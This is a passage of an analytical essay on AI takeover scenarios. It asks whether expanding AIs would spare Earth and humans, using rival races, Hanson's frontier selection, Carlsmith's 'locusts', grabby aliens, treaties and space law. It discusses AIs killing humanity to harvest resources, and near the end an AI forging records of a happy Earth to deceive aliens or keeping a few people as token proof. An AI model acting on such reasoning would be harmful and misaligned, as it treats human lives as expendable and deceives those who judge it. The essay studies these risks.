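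There are good reasons to discount the reluctance. Nobody can picture a hundred billion stars, and most people would probably refuse just as firmly if the offer were ten galaxies or a thousand. The people choosing would also be among the victims, along with everyone they knew. And no utilitarian has actually faced this choice, so Greenblatt could only guess at the answer.

To remove the self-interest, he asked about a future in which humans kept control and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet. Would humans do something as bad as killing the aliens to turn the planet into computers? Readers' answers under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* were mixed. One thought humans might upload the aliens, whether they agreed or not, because the benefits would be so large. Another imagined a planet of conscious beings who wanted to build a machine that would turn them all into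 paperclips, including their children, and predicted that many humans would demand a violent intervention.

A third reader had been considering a calculation that one second of a human life uses matter capable of about 10³⁹ computing operations. If that was a reason for an AI to get rid of biological humans, the reader couldn't see how to avoid concluding that humans themselves would also want this on reflection. The reader called this "kind of heretical" but wasn't convinced it was wrong. Greenblatt's claim may be true of most people, but it wasn't true of everyone in the discussion.

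But difficulty with large numbers can't be the whole explanation for the reluctance. In a familiar ethics case, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and using the visitor's organs. Anyone can picture five people, and most people still think the surgeon must not do it. If people refuse to trade Earth for a galaxy because of the same objection, their refusal is some evidence against a morality that only adds up lives. It is much weaker evidence about whether enough galaxies could ever justify the trade, because people would then have to judge numbers they can't imagine.

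## What rivals would change

A lone agent that waits a year loses one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach, but an agent with a rival could lose half of them or more, because the rival can take any that the agent doesn't claim. The rival might be another group on Earth that starts at about the same time, or a civilisation that began elsewhere and is already expanding.

### A month's head start

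Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal industry, and each can double its industry every year. The careful group spends a month making sure that Earth will stay habitable, so it starts growing a month late. From then on, the hasty group is always larger by a factor of

2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06

This lead stays at 6% however long the race lasts, but the absolute gap doubles every year. After about four years, the gap is as large as either group's starting industry.

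Slower growth would be far worse for the careful group than a late start. If protecting Earth stretched its doubling time from 12 months to 13, the hasty group would be 11 times as large as the careful one after 45 years. Respecting a heat limit on Earth needn't slow growth this way if industry can keep expanding in space.

What a 6% lead is worth depends on the rule for dividing the galaxies.

| Rule | What the careful group loses by starting a month late |
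|---|---|
| First arrival, with equally fast probes | Its whole half, 10 billion galaxies |
| Force | Anything from nothing to its whole half |
| Shares in proportion to industry | About 290 million galaxies |
| Equal shares, agreed beforehand | At most an eighth of a galaxy |

Late starters would fare worst if each galaxy went to whoever arrived first, but they could overcome a month's lead by flying slightly faster. The nearest sizeable galaxy takes 200,000 years to reach at 80% of light speed, so probes that left a month late could get there first by flying less than one part in two million faster. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, that takes about a thousandth of a percent more energy. The group that left early could speed up too, and the two would then compete by using more energy to fly faster.

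If rivals fight, the value of a lead depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. In Frederick Lanchester's classic model of combat, fighting strength is proportional to the square of an army's size, so a group with 6% more forces could wipe out its rival and still have a third of its own left. But if a small garrison can hold a galaxy against a large fleet, that lead gives no advantage.

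Under proportional shares, a one-month delay reduces the careful group's share of the galaxies from 50% to 48.6%. Only a quarter of a galaxy passes beyond the horizon in that month, so the rival makes the loss from the delay about a billion times as large.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt accepts that AIs' slight concern for people might not save them if the AIs are racing to expand their industry and can't coordinate. He limits this exception to cases where an AI would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing humans. In the example, the careful group loses 3% of its galaxies under proportional shares. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans wouldn't accept that loss.

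Restraint by one group might not save anybody either, because both groups are heating the same planet. If the careful group stopped expanding on Earth while the hasty group kept doubling, the careful group would fall behind, and the oceans would boil only about a year later than if both had kept expanding.

### Selection for the fastest

A longer race could change what the racers want. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and send out seeds to settle more. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. The colonists differ in their values, and those values affect how they travel. The expected number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

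G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony has accumulated by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

At a stable frontier, G must equal 1. If colonists could keep up with the frontier and still increase in number, some of their descendants could trade part of that increase for speed and pull ahead, until no surplus was left to trade. A colony at the front may launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one founds another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

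On this picture, the factories and fuel on Earth's surface can be used quickly, while the rock beneath them would take longer to use. Colonists of this kind might leave most of Earth's mass behind and still make the planet uninhabitable.

Hanson finds that, under fairly general conditions, the fastest colonists wait to launch until growth at home starts to slow. If industry is doubling every year, another year at home doubles the number of seeds, which can be worth more than a year's lead. Competition of this kind would therefore make colonists use the solar system more thoroughly before they left.

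Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection needs many generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, with a new generation at each stop, while a launcher in the solar system could send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. In the extreme case, Armstrong and Sandberg say, every colony would be at most two steps from the original civilisation. The probes would have little opportunity to evolve wasteful behaviour, and the original civilisation could more easily control the whole project.

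This is a good answer to gradual selection, but it doesn't stop rivals at home from racing on purpose. *Space races*, a later paper on the same design, concedes that the design was not optimised for speed and that competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies.

Rivals can also give agents a reason to hurry even if they have no use for distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would be content to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will take it and use the resources against them. Since launching takes few resources, each is safer if it goes first. A government might similarly send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents from escaping. The dissidents would also have a reason to hurry, because a group that left fast enough for the edge of the affectable universe could get beyond anyone's reach. In these cases, an agent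 can want an early launch without having linear values.

### Values that hold back

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, in which everyone burns resources but would prefer to go slower. The remedy is to coordinate, and he is optimistic that better technology will make this easier. The second, harder problem arises when some competitors like the race.

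Carlsmith starts from what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips can copy everything the AI does to gain resources, then use them to create happy lives. If this is always possible, having good values doesn't put the utilitarian at a disadvantage. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian can't copy that without destroying the resources it wanted for happy lives, and it can't propose a truce because the locusts aren't losing anything they value.

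Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as another possible weakness. In the race between the two groups, a month's delay would only slightly reduce a group's share if resources were divided proportionally, and slightly faster probes could make up for it. Protection that slowed growth year after year would be a much greater handicap, and it could be decisive if resources were allocated by first arrival or force.

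Carlsmith's remedy is to stop locust-like agents from being created, or from growing powerful enough to matter. He finds this frightening too, since it might require intense control over everyone else and could end in tyranny or stagnation. He also thinks that a locust world might contain consciousness and variety, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. One reader of his talk guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value, and more if space combat didn't favour defenders. Carlsmith is struck by how often people tell him they are confident that space combat favours defenders.

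Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also makes the outcome depend on coordination. Our descendants can choose how to behave at the frontier if they coordinate strongly during a crucial era; otherwise, selection will determine their behavior.

### Neighbours in other galaxies

Other civilisations might already be expanding towards us. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No species like ours can arise inside a grabby civilisation's territory.

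The model tries to explain why humans appeared so early. It assumes that intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, so most intelligent life should appear on long-lived planets far in the future. If grabby civilisations filled the universe before then, only species that appeared early would see an empty sky, which would explain why humans are early.

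Three numbers fix the model. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear from today's date. They get the speed of expansion from the fact that astronomers don't see any. Slow expanders would fill large parts of our sky, whereas the territory of fast ones would usually reach us soon after its light did. They conclude that grabby civilisations:

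- expand at more than half the speed of light
- already control 40–50% of the universe
- will each end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies
- could meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If this is right, neighbours will stop our descendants long before the horizon does. Suppose that both sides expand at the same speed and stop where they meet. If our side leaves a year late, the border ends up half a year's travel closer to home. The share of our eventual territory lost is therefore roughly

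3 ÷ (2 × years until the meeting)

The table pairs early meetings with small territories and compares both cases with a universe that has no neighbours.

| What limits expansion | Share lost per year of delay | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours met after 200 million years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | One every 1,300 years |
| Neighbours met after 2 billion years | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One every 44 years |
| The event horizon alone | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Three a year |

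An agent that cares about its share would lose four to 40 times as much from a year's delay if it had neighbours, though still less than a hundred-millionth. An agent that cares about the number of galaxies it gets would lose far fewer than it would without neighbours. Neighbours would also settle the galaxies it lost. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson points out that if we are going to meet aliens, "not all future universe value depends on our actions now". An agent that cares about happy lives, whoever creates them, would lose only the difference between the lives it would have created in those galaxies and the lives its neighbours create there.

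Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life, and later for humans, until geological processes changed it. Humans would then have appeared roughly when conditions first allowed. Without hard steps, the grabby aliens model would have much less to explain, though Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it.

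Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps and considers only how often self-spreading machines appear, how fast they travel and when they could first have started. At a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Whether this makes neighbours likely depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like us, Kipping's rough calculation favours a universe about 63% full, but a rival rule gives almost no guidance.

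The speed estimate also assumes that alien territory is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving obvious traces, which would make an apparently empty sky weaker evidence that nobody is coming. Hanson and colleagues accept that present observations can't determine the speed if aliens change their territory only subtly.

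Carlsmith prefers a simpler explanation for the empty sky, that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large. He calls the reasoning behind grabby aliens "very fancy". How much we would lose by delaying depends on which explanation is right, but even with the earliest meeting in the table, a month's delay would lose us less than a billionth of our territory.

### Agreements to leave Earth alone

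Rivals at home create much stronger pressure to hurry than distant aliens do, but they can also remove that pressure by agreeing to wait. If both groups in the example wait a month, neither gets ahead, and together they lose a quarter of a galaxy. The careful group's expected loss under proportional shares falls from 290 million galaxies to an eighth of a galaxy.

The hasty group has no reason of its own to sign, but the careful group could easily persuade it. The hasty group too would lose an eighth of a galaxy by waiting, and the careful group could give it a whole galaxy and still be far better off. Even locusts, which wouldn't agree to stop burning galaxies, might agree to burn one planet fewer in return for more galaxies elsewhere.

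Such an agreement would have to survive cheating. With yearly doubling, a group that secretly started a month early would gain a 6% lead, and its rival would have little time to respond. Some violations would be hard to hide, because large factories on Earth give off heat and a large swarm dims the Sun. Secret factories on the far side of an asteroid would be harder to spot, but they wouldn't harm Earth. An agreement that covered only Earth would therefore be easier to enforce than one that fixed a common launch date.

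The prospect of meeting aliens later might also give an AI a reason to spare people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that aliens who cared about humans could reward an AI for keeping them alive. Even a small reward could be enough, since by the estimates above even a year's delay would lose the AI at most a fortieth of a galaxy. Aliens might also judge how an AI would treat them by how it had treated the weaker species that built it.

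The prospect of a reward gives an AI some reason to keep humans alive, but it is a weak protection for Earth. It depends on the AI expecting to meet somebody who cares and who can check what happened. An AI that had killed everyone would have hundreds of millions of years to forge records of a happy Earth. An AI could also keep a few people in a shelter as proof, without protecting the planet.

### Who owns the sunlight

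Existing law covers little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space, including the Moon and planets, as territory, whether by declaring sovereignty or by use or occupation. It also lets everyone use space and makes governments responsible for supervising their own companies. Banning claims while allowing use is uncomfortably close to Hanson's frontier, where nobody owns an oasis until somebody lands on it.

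Countries disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines in space. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract there, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Countries that sign the US-led Artemis Accords accept that extraction isn't in itself a national claim. Under the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind and members are to set up an international system for sharing the benefits, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

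Newer proposals are meant to settle the question before large-scale mining begins. A United Nations working group has been discussing draft principles for space resources since 2025, but these would be nonbinding recommendations. Researchers at Forethought argued in 2025 for early international agreement on how to allocate resources in space, so that an industrial explosion doesn't let whoever is ahead take nearly all of them. Such an agreement could fix each party's share in advance instead of leaving resources to whoever arrives first, which would remove most of the penalty for sparing Earth.

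None of these laws or proposals protects the sunlight that Earth now receives. An influential set of draft rules published in 2019 by an international group in The Hague excludes solar energy from its definition of a space resource, except where someone collects it at rare and especially valuable sites. This leaves out the resource that a Dyson swarm would take, though it made sense for lunar mining, where one company's solar panels rarely shade another's.

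Other treaties offer partial protection. A 1977 convention bans hostile changes to the environment, including outer space, so it would probably prohibit a country from deliberately dimming the Sun over an enemy, but it wouldn't prohibit a swarm built for industry. Under a 1972 convention, a country must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, but nobody has tested whether failed harvests in a satellite's shadow would count.

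To protect sunlight, a treaty would have to limit the total shade and heat from all swarms, because many small ones could do as much harm as a single large one. Governments could enforce such a limit only while they still controlled the industry building the swarms.
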